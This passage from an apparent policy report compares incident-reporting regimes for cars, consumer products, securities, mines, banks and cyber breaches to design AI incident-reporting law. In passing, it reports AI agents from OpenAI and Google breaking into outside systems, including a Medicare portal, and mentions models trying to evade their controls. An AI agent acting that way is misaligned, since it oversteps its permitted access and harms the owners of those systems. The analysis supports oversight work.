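| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag opening, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
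| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle in the crash | Monthly | No report |

The reporting threshold depends on facts that are easy to observe. A company doesn't have to decide whether its software caused the crash, only whether the software was on and whether, for example, an air bag opened. When hospital staff failed to report harm, it was often because they didn't think anyone had made an error. An AI law could avoid this problem by requiring a report whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without permission, whoever was at fault.

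The deadline starts when the company has "notice" of a crash. A news story, a lawsuit or a customer's complaint can count as notice, even if the company hasn't checked whether it's accurate. A company therefore can't delay its report until it has finished investigating, as OpenAI did after the Medicare break-in.

### How NHTSA relaxed the order

The order originally gave companies one day to report serious crashes. In 2023 NHTSA introduced a five-day deadline for less serious ones (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). In 2025 the Trump administration kept the order's basic structure but made the reporting duties much lighter, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Some observers had expected a repeal.

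The 2025 version gave companies five days for serious crashes too. NHTSA reasoned that a one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often took several days to follow up. It also noted that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly notable crash. NHTSA estimates that the order now takes companies 19,208 hours of work a year, down from 31,319. In 2026 it sought approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years.

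NHTSA may have been wrong to cut the requirement that companies file a report each month even if they had nothing to disclose. This was tedious, but it meant a company had to state explicitly that it had nothing to disclose, and NHTSA could check that statement and punish the company if it was false. Now a company that files nothing may have had no crashes, failed to notice them or decided to hide them. AI developers' silence is ambiguous in the same way, and a short signed statement each month would reduce the ambiguity with little effort.

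### What the crash reports can show

The reports are good for finding particular crashes to investigate but poor for comparing companies, because the order doesn't collect the number of miles each company's vehicles drive with the system on. Suppose one company's vehicles crash 50 times in 100 million miles, and another's crash 10 times in 5 million. The second company would report a fifth as many crashes, even though its vehicles crash four times as often per mile.

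Companies also differ in how many crashes they hear about. Some cars automatically send their maker data after a crash. A manufacturer whose cars don't do this may learn of a crash only if someone complains or sues, so it may look safer because it knows about fewer crashes. NHTSA also notes that companies reporting under earlier versions of the order sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

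Near misses are missing too. If a car runs a red light and nobody hits anything, the company has no crash to report. NHTSA can still learn of such events in other ways. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, and lists drivers' complaints and media reports as well as reports under the order among its causes. (Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system.)

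The public sees less than NHTSA does because companies can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the vehicle was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. These are some of the most useful details for understanding a failure. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Missouri in which Tesla's filing shows that driver assistance was on, but the filing is redacted. Without the order, the public might not have learned that driver assistance was on.

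The strongest evidence that the order works is the investigations it has prompted. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports under the order led the agency in October 2024 to examine whether Tesla's system could detect when poor visibility was impairing it and warn the driver. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars. In March 2026 NHTSA replaced it with a more advanced inquiry into about 3.2 million cars, a stage that Shepardson and Sriram (2026) say typically precedes a possible recall. NHTSA took 17 months to reach that stage, so requiring companies to report within a few days doesn't guarantee that the regulator will respond quickly.

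### Cruise's missing detail

A company can file a report that leaves out the most important facts. In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by GM-owned Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging.

NHTSA fined Cruise for the incomplete reports, and Cruise also agreed to pay a criminal fine for filing a false one. Cruise probably lost more when California suspended its permits to operate cars without a driver. GM later abandoned the robotaxi business. AI developers generally don't need a permit to train a model or run it internally, so a regulator would have no similar way to stop a developer that misled it.

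The case was also unusually easy to prove, because the car had recorded the crash on video and the pedestrian's injuries were known. If an AI developer left the worst part of an incident out of its report, a regulator might need the full logs to discover the omission.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting because Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA 2025). Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning about the crash. Tesla sent many of them in a single batch and others gradually. It blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

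NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter the agency sent Tesla in September, lists more than 120 reports that may have been late. The agency asks when Tesla first learned of each crash, because the deadline starts then. If faulty equipment did keep Tesla from learning about the crashes, many of the reports may have been legally on time. Like some other reporting duties, this rule can reward ignorance, because it gives a company little reason to make sure its equipment works.

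In its September letter, NHTSA also told Tesla to list every reportable crash it knew about from customers' claims but had not reported. NHTSA dropped this demand in a new version in October, and instead asked how Tesla handles such claims and why it had not reported a crash that killed four people, which *The Independent* had covered. It also asked whether Tesla had finished searching its older data for crashes it had missed. Asking about a process is less likely to reveal unreported crashes than asking for a list, although NHTSA added a broader question in October about any data for which Tesla's reporting might still be incomplete.

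Tesla had until 21 November 2025 to reply. NHTSA doesn't seem to have announced a penalty or closed the audit since then. The latest evidence is weak. *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe*, a blog post by the car-parts seller TParts, listed the audit as still open in April 2026.

The maximum penalty is $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. If NHTSA proved that 120 of Tesla's reports were late and treated them as one series, the fine could reach that limit once the reports averaged about 42 days late. Further delay would not increase Tesla's fine, so the limit weakens the penalty for serious delays.

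### The 24-hour rule for consumer products

The US rule for consumer products is stricter on paper. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been injured. The rule therefore covers some flaws and near misses that the automated-driving order leaves out, but it also requires more judgement, because it is harder to decide whether a hazard is "substantial" than whether an air bag opened.

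Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, broke the rule with a treadmill that could pull people and objects underneath it. The company received reports of this long before it told the commission, and a child had died by the time it did. It later paid a civil penalty, partly for the delay.

The Chinese appliance maker Gree waited months to report that its dehumidifiers could overheat and catch fire. American prosecutors criminally charged the company, and a jury later convicted two executives at its US business of failing to report the defect.

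Both companies had a clear duty and a very short deadline, so a lack of law doesn't explain their silence. A company that expects to stop selling a product once it reports a hazard can keep earning money by waiting. If the product makes a profit of $2 million a month, waiting 18 months earns the company $36 million. A $20 million fine wouldn't cancel this gain even if the company were certain to be caught, and a lower chance of discovery would make the fine even less of a deterrent. Lawsuits from injured customers add to the cost, but they may come years later.

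The threat of prison gives executives a stronger personal reason to report defects than a company fine, which shareholders pay. But employees who fear prosecution may avoid putting their worries in writing, and an engineer's written warning is often the best evidence that a company knew about a danger. Prosecutors can limit this effect by charging only people who deliberately hid a hazard, not those who misjudged one.

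### What an AI mandate needs besides the duty

An office that receives AI incident reports needs enough staff with the right training to read them, and someone has to remain responsible for each unresolved warning when staff leave. AI models could do the first reading, which would have helped the NHTSA employee with 330 complaints a day. But the office would have to check what the models skipped, or it could repeat NHTSA's experience with GM's Word files. A reasonable test would be to have specialists read a sample of the reports the models dismissed.

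The office also needs a common denominator to turn counts of break-ins into rates. For agents, this could be hours run or tasks attempted, counted separately for agents with and without internet access. Developers would also have to say what share of their logs they had searched and how. They should be able to produce these figures, because OpenAI said it had reviewed billions of runs to find the Medicare break-in.

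Penalties have to exceed what a company gains by staying silent. A consumer product company gains mostly the profit from continued sales, but an AI developer could gain several more months of uninterrupted training and testing, which may be worth far more than NHTSA's $139 million penalty limit. A fine that grew with the length of the delay and the developer's spending on the model would be harder to dismiss as a business cost. The regulator could reduce the fine for developers that search their old records and report what they find, so that they still have a reason to look for forgotten failures.

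## Mandatory disclosure in financial markets

US lawmakers have several times extended financial disclosure duties to a new group of companies without changing the rules for similar companies. Economists can compare the two groups before and after each change, which researchers can rarely do for drugs or cars. Share prices also give a quick measure of how much investors valued the disclosures.

### The dispute over the first securities laws

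After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which together required companies listed on stock exchanges to publish information about their finances. The economist George Stigler (1964) found little benefit to investors. New shares sold under these laws had not clearly given buyers better returns, relative to the market, than new shares sold before them.

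George Benston (1973) was also sceptical. Many companies had published accounts voluntarily before the law, and Benston found little evidence of fraud in those accounts. The law also didn't seem to make shares less risky at companies it forced to disclose, compared with companies that were already disclosing. We would expect results like these if unravelling had already brought out most of what investors wanted to know.

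One finding in the law's favour was that returns on new shares varied less after it than before. Supporters argued that investors could now judge risky shares better. Opponents replied that risky companies had stopped selling shares to the public, and they could point to a shift towards private borrowing, especially by riskier companies.

The early studies couldn't settle the matter because the law covered all exchange-listed companies at once, in the middle of the Great Depression. Benston compared companies that had to start disclosing with companies that already did, but the law affected the second group too, because they could no longer stop in a bad year. AI developers, whose safety promises were voluntary, have dropped some that became inconvenient.

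### The 1964 extension

In 1964, Congress extended the disclosure rules to large companies whose shares traded over the counter (through dealers instead of on an exchange). *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compared these companies with similar ones on the New York and American stock exchanges, which had been subject to the rules since 1934.

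Greenstone and colleagues measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's gain that general market movements don't explain. The newly covered companies most affected by the law had abnormal returns of about 3.5% in the weeks around the news that they had begun to comply. They also had large abnormal returns between the law's proposal and its start, but none afterwards. Their operating performance improved relative to that of unaffected companies.

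Investors therefore seem to have thought the disclosures were worth more to them than they cost. But if disclosure raises a company's share price, the companies' failure to volunteer it is odd. Greenstone and colleagues suggest that mandatory disclosure makes managers focus on shareholders' interests, which managers may not welcome. Some of the shareholders' gain may have come at the expense of the insiders who controlled the companies, so the price rise doesn't prove that society as a whole was better off.

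Battalio and colleagues (2011) doubted that the law had raised share prices. They studied over-the-counter companies that announced a move to the New York Stock Exchange. Before 1964 the move brought new disclosure duties, but afterwards large companies already had them. If the duties were valuable, the announcement should have raised share prices more before 1964 than after, but the researchers found no significant difference. They also found that most over-the-counter companies already had to send certified accounts to shareholders each year under the rules of the dealers' association.

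The law may therefore have added less new information than it seems. Battalio and colleagues also suggested that the large gains could be an error, because abnormal returns are hard to measure over long periods. This explanation is less convincing, since the same difficulty should also have produced false gains after the law took effect. It also doesn't explain the 3.5% gain, which Greenstone and colleagues measured over only a few weeks.

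### Companies that left rather than disclose

The 1964 law left out smaller companies. Many of them traded on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic system for quoting share prices, without filing accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the disclosure laws. By the late 1990s, regulators worried that the board was attracting fraud. From January 1999, new companies on the board had to file regular financial reports, and existing ones had to start by June 2000. A company that refused would lose its place on the board, but the SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004) notes that the company could move to another system, such as the less regulated Pink Sheets.

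Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, reports figures from an early version of the main study of the rule. About three-quarters of the companies that had not previously filed with the SEC left the board. Of the 5,613 companies on the board to which the rule applied in January 1999, only 1,920 still traded there by June 2001. The number of securities on the Pink Sheets rose from around 3,000 to more than 6,000.

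In *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, Bushee and Leuz (2005) found very different effects on three groups of companies. Liquidity here means how easily investors can buy and sell a share without moving its price.

| Companies | Share price | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|
| Left the board | Fell | Fell |
| Stayed and began to file | Fell around the rule change | Rose once they complied |
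| Already filed | Rose around key announcements | Rose permanently |

The companies that already filed gained, even though the rule did not require them to disclose anything new. Bushee and Leuz think the rule had benefits beyond the companies it forced to disclose. For example, investors may have trusted the whole board more once every company on it had to file. This evidence depends on a comparison with small NASDAQ companies, which may have differed in other ways.

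A mandate could similarly relieve candid AI developers of the extra scrutiny that Arnold and Llerena describe, because their rivals would have to disclose too. Developers that already disclose a lot may therefore have a selfish reason to support one.

In 2020 the SEC made leaving much less attractive by changing a rule so that dealers could no longer publicly quote the shares of companies that didn't publish current information. Bartlett and Honigsberg, in *When Disclosure Pays*, studied more than 3,000 over-the-counter securities whose issuers didn't publish such information. About 800 companies began disclosing before the deadline in September 2021. The others lost their public quotes, and the proportion of their securities with both a buying and a selling price fell from about 90% to under 15%.

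Share prices of the companies that began disclosing rose 19.5% more than the market in the three days after the companies first signalled that they would comply. Even companies with no revenue or growing losses gained. Investors were probably reacting largely to the news that they would still be able to trade the shares easily, so the 19.5% does not measure the information's value. Bartlett and Honigsberg also warn that the insiders who decide whether a company discloses may have different interests from other shareholders.

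Disclosure rules can be expensive for small companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, made auditors check companies' internal controls. Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below the size at which this requirement applied, and found that it raised audit fees by 86%, or about $530,000 for the average company in the sample. Later changes to the rules probably reduced the cost. Some companies took steps to stay below the threshold.

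Frontier developers can afford the paperwork, and a company that sells AI models worldwide has no obvious equivalent of the Pink Sheets to move to. But if a reporting duty covers only models available to the public, a developer can still avoid it by keeping a risky model for internal use.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

Financial disclosures can protect workers as well as investors. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller responded by adding a mine safety rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The rule required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their serious safety violations, proposed penalties and deaths. If an inspector found an imminent danger, the owner had to tell investors within four business days.

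All this information was already public. Government inspectors visit underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, and the Mine Safety and Health Administration usually puts the results online within a day. But few people visited the agency's website, which listed violations mine by mine. To judge a company that owned many mines, an investor had to find and combine the records for each one.

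*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) tests whether it matters where a company's safety record appears. It compares mines belonging to the 151 owners under the new rule with mines whose owners didn't file with the SEC. Both groups had the same inspectors and safety laws, and safety had followed similar trends in both during the ten years before the rule.

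After the rule, violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% in the first group relative to the second.

If inspectors had become more lenient because a serious violation could now embarrass a company in front of its investors, we would expect them to record more minor violations, which owners didn't have to include in their financial reports. Christensen and colleagues found no such increase. Public anger after the disaster might also have put more pressure on SEC-registered companies than on others. To check this, they looked at an earlier safety law, passed in 2006 after similar accidents, which applied to all mines. The two groups responded to it in the same way.

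Coal mines under the new rule became safer but produced less per hour of work. Christensen and colleagues put the loss at about 0.9%, although they describe this figure in one place as a fall in productivity and in another as extra labour costs as a share of revenue. They did not calculate whether the safety gains outweighed this loss.

Owners seem to have improved safety partly because of investors. When a company announced an imminent danger, its shares fell 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. Funds that advertise socially responsible investment sold the most. Investors reacted more strongly when a company announced a danger itself than when the news appeared only on the government website. The announcements may also have made it harder for executives to claim they didn't know about unsafe conditions.

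This is encouraging for AI reporting because it suggests that presentation can matter even when a disclosure contains nothing new. Much of what developers disclose about failures is scattered across blog posts, technical reports and conference talks. A regulator could require each developer to keep one list of its incidents in a standard format and include it in an annual report.

But government inspectors had already found the violations that the mine rule required owners to disclose. An owner therefore gained nothing by looking less carefully, and would have found it hard to leave out a violation that anyone could look up. AI developers have no comparable inspectors, so an annual list from them could be far less complete.

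### When banks report too much

Banking is the best-known cautionary example of excessive reporting. Criminals launder money, often through banks, to hide where it came from. US banks must report every cash transaction over $10,000, but criminals can avoid this by making several smaller deposits. Since 1996, banks have therefore also had to file a suspicious activity report about anything they find suspicious. The rules deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that criminals can't learn exactly what to avoid.

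A bank that misses a case of money laundering can face a large fine. AmSouth Bank, for example, had to pay $50 million in 2004. But banks pay nothing for reporting innocent customers. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, shows how this imbalance can produce so many reports that they stop being useful.

In the model, a bank monitors a transaction and gets an imperfect sign of whether it is laundering. The bank can report the transaction or stay silent, but it can't convey everything it knows in a short report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank handles 10,000 transactions, 100 of which are laundering, and that its monitoring classifies 90% of each kind correctly:

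| The transaction looks | Laundering | Legal | Chance that it is laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Normal | 10 | 8,910 | 0.1% |

If the bank reports only the suspicious-looking transactions, about one report in 12 is a real case. If it reports everything, one in 100 is, a rate the government already knew without the reports. If the government can investigate 500 reports, it will catch about 42 cases when the bank is selective, but only five when the bank reports everything.

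The size of the fine determines which of these happens. In a simplified version of the model, a bank will report a transaction if

*qIF* > *k*

Here *q* is the chance that the transaction is laundering, *I* is the chance that the government would discover this without a report, *F* is the fine for not reporting and *k* is the cost of filing a report. If filing costs $20 and the government would discover one case in ten, the bank reports suspicious-looking transactions once the fine exceeds $2,400. Above about $178,000, even a tiny risk of the fine outweighs the cost of filing, so the bank also reports normal-looking transactions, and only a fine between these two amounts produces useful reports.

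Takáts concludes from this that the fine should be lower when laundering is more harmful. The government puts more effort into investigating more harmful crimes, which raises *I* and already gives banks a stronger reason to report. If *I* doubles in the example, the bank starts reporting everything at a fine of about $89,000. Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, since every unnecessary report makes the others less useful.

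It is less clear how much this happens in practice. In an early version of the paper, from 2006, Takáts pointed out that US fines and reports had both risen over the previous decade, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, while money laundering prosecutions had fallen. Regulators had also complained of "defensive filing", in which banks report mainly to protect themselves. Both observations fit the model, but prosecutions also depend on budgets and prosecutors' priorities, so the fall is weak evidence that the reports had become less useful.

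Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks doesn't have to produce useless reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to report more, particularly when the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This may be because inspectors can examine how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for missed cases gives the bank a reason to report as much as possible.

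An AI regulator could have the same problem on a larger scale. If one run in a million looked odd, the billions of runs that OpenAI searched for break-ins would include thousands of odd ones. A developer that feared a huge fine for missing a warning sign might report them all, and the regulator would have to find the next Medicare break-in among them.

In Takáts's model, a penalty large enough to deter silence can backfire when the duty is vague. A regulator could address this by setting higher penalties for clearer duties. If the law requires a report whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without permission, a developer has little reason to report thousands of other events to be safe, so the fine can be very high. The $10,000 cash rule works like this, since an inspector can easily check whether a bank filed the report. For vaguer events, such as signs that a model is trying to evade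 its controls, lower fines and regular inspections would probably work better.

A developer could also rate how serious each event is, which would give the regulator more information than in Takáts's model, where the only choice is whether to report. The developer might underrate embarrassing failures, but the regulator could check a sample of the events it rated minor.

### Investors and everyone else

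Financial disclosure works partly because investors can respond almost immediately. When a company publishes bad news, they can sell its shares, and the lower price hurts managers who own shares or fear for their jobs. People harmed by AI failures often have no such option. An Australian who learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare portal could not switch to another public health insurance scheme, and may never have been an OpenAI customer.

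Investors might pressure AI developers on the public's behalf, as they seem to have done for miners. A 0.41% fall at a company worth $500 billion would cost its shareholders about $2 billion, nearly 15 times NHTSA's maximum penalty for a related series of violations. But a single incident would probably have a smaller effect on a company that large. AI is also only one part of Google's business, and Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public when it disclosed its agents' break-ins.

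Investors care mostly about harm that will cost the company money. If an agent damages the systems of people who never find out who was responsible, the developer may face no lawsuits and lose no customers. Its share price could even rise if the incident showed that its model was unusually capable.

Pressure from investors can also discourage disclosure. Kothari and colleagues (2009) found evidence consistent with managers holding back bad news because they worry about their careers. Mine owners had little chance to hide bad news because the inspectors' findings were already online, but AI developers often could hide it.

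The public can act on some AI disclosures. Business customers can change suppliers, and the owner of a website can block an agent or fix the weakness it used, but only if they are warned in time and told what to look for. Investors can use an annual total of incidents to compare companies, but Services Australia needed to know in August which of its portals an agent had entered. An AI reporting law modelled on financial disclosure would therefore need a separate duty to warn the people affected, with a much shorter deadline.

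## Reports of data breaches and cyber attacks

When criminals break into a company's computers, the company may be the only victim that knows. The United States has tried three ways of getting companies to report attacks. State laws require them to warn the people whose data leaked, a federal law protects them if they share details of attacks with the government, and a stock market rule requires them to tell investors about serious attacks. All three cover similar events, so differences in their results probably depend more on the rules themselves than they would in a comparison of airlines with hospitals.

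### Warning the people whose data leaked

California's breach notification law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every US state had passed one. These laws require an organisation to tell people when someone may have obtained their personal information, such as a name together with a driver's licence number. Legislators hoped that people would protect themselves, for example by closing an account, and that companies would improve their security to avoid the embarrassment of reporting a breach.

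Because states adopted disclosure laws at different times, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity thefts reported to the Federal Trade Commission in each state from 2002 to 2009, and adjusted for differences in income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. The published version estimates that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. An earlier version estimated a reduction of 5.7%, with an error range of 1.7% to 9.8%, and valued it at about $87 million a year.

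Romanosky and colleagues describe this as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the earlier version measures all reported identity theft. If breaches cause 35% of identity theft, the highest share mentioned in the published version, breach-related theft would have to fall by about 17% to reduce the total by 6.1%. That would be a large effect for notification letters, which many people ignore. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring they were offered. Better security at companies might explain the rest of the fall, but the study could not separate its effect from that of the letters. It also found that stricter laws worked no better than weaker ones.

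Later studies disagree about whether the laws work. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no fall in the misuse of data over the longer term. The finding on the number of breaches is hard to interpret because more disclosure could hide a real fall. The misuse finding is a more serious challenge to the 6% estimate.

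Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, may explain some of the disagreement by separating the laws' provisions. Kesari compared each state with a weighted mix of other states and found that the provisions had very different effects:

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Company must also notify a state regulator | About −10% |
| Duty to notify covers encrypted data | About −10% |
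| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −3% to −5% |
| People affected can sue | −3% to −5% |
| Company must notify even if it thinks the risk of harm is low | About +5% |

The last result is odd, since a warning shouldn't cause identity theft. People who receive too many harmless warnings may ignore the important ones, much as investigators can miss real money laundering among banks' defensive reports. But Kesari measured complaints, so the increase may partly reflect worried people filing more of them. Overall, the evidence suggests that notification laws help modestly at best, and help more when a regulator also hears about the breach.

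### Legal protection without a duty

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the most direct test of whether safe harbour alone gets companies to share. Sharing under the act is voluntary. The act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address it came from, provided they first remove irrelevant personal information. It also protects them from antitrust law and freedom of information requests, and limits regulators' use of the information against them.

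In 2016, the US cybersecurity agency CISA opened a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes these signs, or indicators, between its members in real time. According to GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*, companies and other organisations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share such information before the act. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security has tracked what happened next in a series of audits. The latest, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives these figures:

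| Year | Federal members | Other members | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

The number of indicators depends mostly on one or two large contributors. It collapsed in 2022 because a federal agency stopped sharing indicators, after having contributed about 9 million. The Record reports that the agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information into the service. The number recovered in 2024 because a cybersecurity platform joined and contributed more than 8 million. Without that platform, the total would have been under 2.3 million.

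Membership is a better guide to how many companies are willing to take part. The number of non-federal members fell by 65% from 2020 to 2024, although the legal protection had not changed, so safe harbour was not enough to keep them. The inspector general blames CISA for doing too little to recruit and retain members. Some members may also have left because the information was disappointing. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* reports that in 2019 and 2020, when membership was highest, the information was not always good enough to identify and stop threats.

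The members that the inspector general interviewed for the latest audit found the service useful. But only 10 of the 135 members asked for feedback gave any, and satisfied members may have been more likely to reply. The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year per member, based on its 2024 membership.

Another likely reason so few members contribute is that they receive indicators free whether or not they share any. However, a small company may see few attacks worth sharing. The platform that joined in 2024 passes on data its customers contribute, so they don't each have to join the government's service. AI developers could similarly agree to share reports of certain events automatically, such as an agent reaching an outside website during a test that was supposed to be isolated. Lawyers and managers would then have fewer chances to withhold such reports.

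The act also protects the sharing that companies do through industry groups and directly with one another, so the service's decline doesn't prove that the act failed. According to Mondaq, a joint report by several inspectors general found sharing under the act adequate overall, although barriers remained. Industry values the protection. In November 2026, associations of critical infrastructure operators asked Congress to renew it for another ten years, calling the need urgent because of threats from AI (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

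Congress has struggled to keep the protection in force. The act expired at the end of September 2025, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses since then. Congress later extended the act to September 2026 and then, in a temporary funding bill, to 11 December. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, won't accept a long-term renewal without a provision on speech. A company has reason to hesitate before setting up a new data feed if its legal protection may disappear within weeks.

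Even a thriving service for sharing indicators of cyber attacks would be weak evidence that safe harbour makes companies admit failures, because an indicator describes the attacker and can come from an attack that the company stopped. The AI equivalent would be a developer warning its rivals about a criminal's prompts, which is much less embarrassing than reporting that its own agent had broken into a website.

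### Telling investors within four business days

Since 18 December 2023, companies listed on US stock markets have had to disclose material cyber attacks to the SEC, and so to the public. An attack is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company has four business days to file, counted from when it decides the attack is material, not from when it discovers the attack (Debevoise 2024). The rule forbids unreasonable delay in deciding, but a company that reasonably needs 30 days to assess an attack can still file on time more than a month after discovering it.

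At first, companies used this discretion to disclose more than they had to. Of the first ten to file, seven were unsure whether the attack was material and only one, the clothing company VF, said it was, according to Bloomberg Law's *Companies Take Conservative Approach to New SEC Rules*. The SEC's staff worried that investors would misread these filings, so in May 2024 they asked companies to use Item 1.05, the mandatory part of the form, only for attacks they had judged material, and to report any others under the voluntary Item 8.01.

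Debevoise (2025) found that six companies disclosed attacks under the voluntary item in 2024 before the staff's statement, and 28 did so after it. Twenty-six companies had used the mandatory item by February 2025. By May 2026, the totals were 29 under the mandatory item and 50 under the voluntary one, according to compliancehub.wiki (2026), which cites a newer count by Debevoise. If the two counts used the same method, only three more companies made mandatory filings in those 15 months.

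Many of the filings contained little information. Only nine of the first 26 companies to use the mandatory item identified a material impact, and two of those did so in a later amendment. IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025) describes a separate report in which fewer than 10% of disclosed attacks came with a description of material impact. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that the mandatory filings still gave more detail than the voluntary ones about the systems and data affected.

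Twenty-nine companies in almost two and a half years seems very few. Some companies may be interpreting "material" in their own favor to hide serious attacks, but many attacks don't matter much to investors. If a company worth $100 billion loses the medical records of 50,000 people, the cost may be too small to affect its share price, however much the loss matters to the patients. An AI reporting law that used this threshold could miss most agent break-ins, particularly at the largest developers.

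Criminals have tried to exploit the rule. In November 2023, the ransomware group ALPHV said it had stolen data from MeridianLink, which makes software for lenders. When the company didn't pay, the group complained to the SEC that MeridianLink had failed to disclose the attack within four days. The complaint had no legal basis, because the rule did not take effect until the following month, but it showed how a criminal could threaten to expose a company that misses the deadline. That threat raises *p* in the decision rule. It works only against a company that is hiding an attack, so prompt disclosure would remove it.

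A stronger objection, from banks, is that the rule can force a company to publicise an attack while it is still going on. Banking associations asked the SEC to repeal the rule in May 2025, arguing among other things that ransomware groups could exploit the information (RANE's *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules*). The rule lets the attorney general delay a disclosure that would seriously threaten national security or public safety, but most attacks wouldn't qualify. The SEC asked for comments on its cyber disclosure rules in January 2026, though it doesn't seem to have proposed repealing this one.

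The same banking associations want Congress to renew the 2015 sharing act. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (2026) explains that they see no contradiction, because banks already report attacks confidentially to their regulators. This is a reasonable argument for telling the government before the public, but it doesn't support purely voluntary reporting, because those confidential reports are mandatory.

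### The attacks that companies withheld

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, studied cyber attacks on listed companies before the SEC rule existed. They compared attacks that the companies disclosed with attacks that the companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% for the disclosed attacks, but by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was discovered.

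The difference suggests that companies disclosed the milder attacks and withheld the more severe ones. Amir and colleagues also estimated that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance that one had happened. These results suggest that unravelling stopped early.

Two weaknesses in the comparison could make withheld attacks look worse than they were. Outsiders are more likely to discover a severe attack than a trivial one, so the study probably missed many small attacks that companies also withheld. Investors may also have punished companies for the concealment, not just for the attack. However, the study could not include severe attacks that nobody discovered, so it can't show how much companies hid in total.

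The study is some of the best evidence for the critics' claim that voluntary disclosure misses the most important incidents. There is much less evidence from AI companies, but OpenAI's long silence about the Medicare break-in and Google's about its three break-ins are consistent with the claim. Anthropic's early disclosures are exceptions.

### A US duty that has not started

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after attacks on the Colonial Pipeline and the software company SolarWinds. Companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, will have to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The law gives these reports legal protection and lets CISA subpoena a company that it believes has failed to report.

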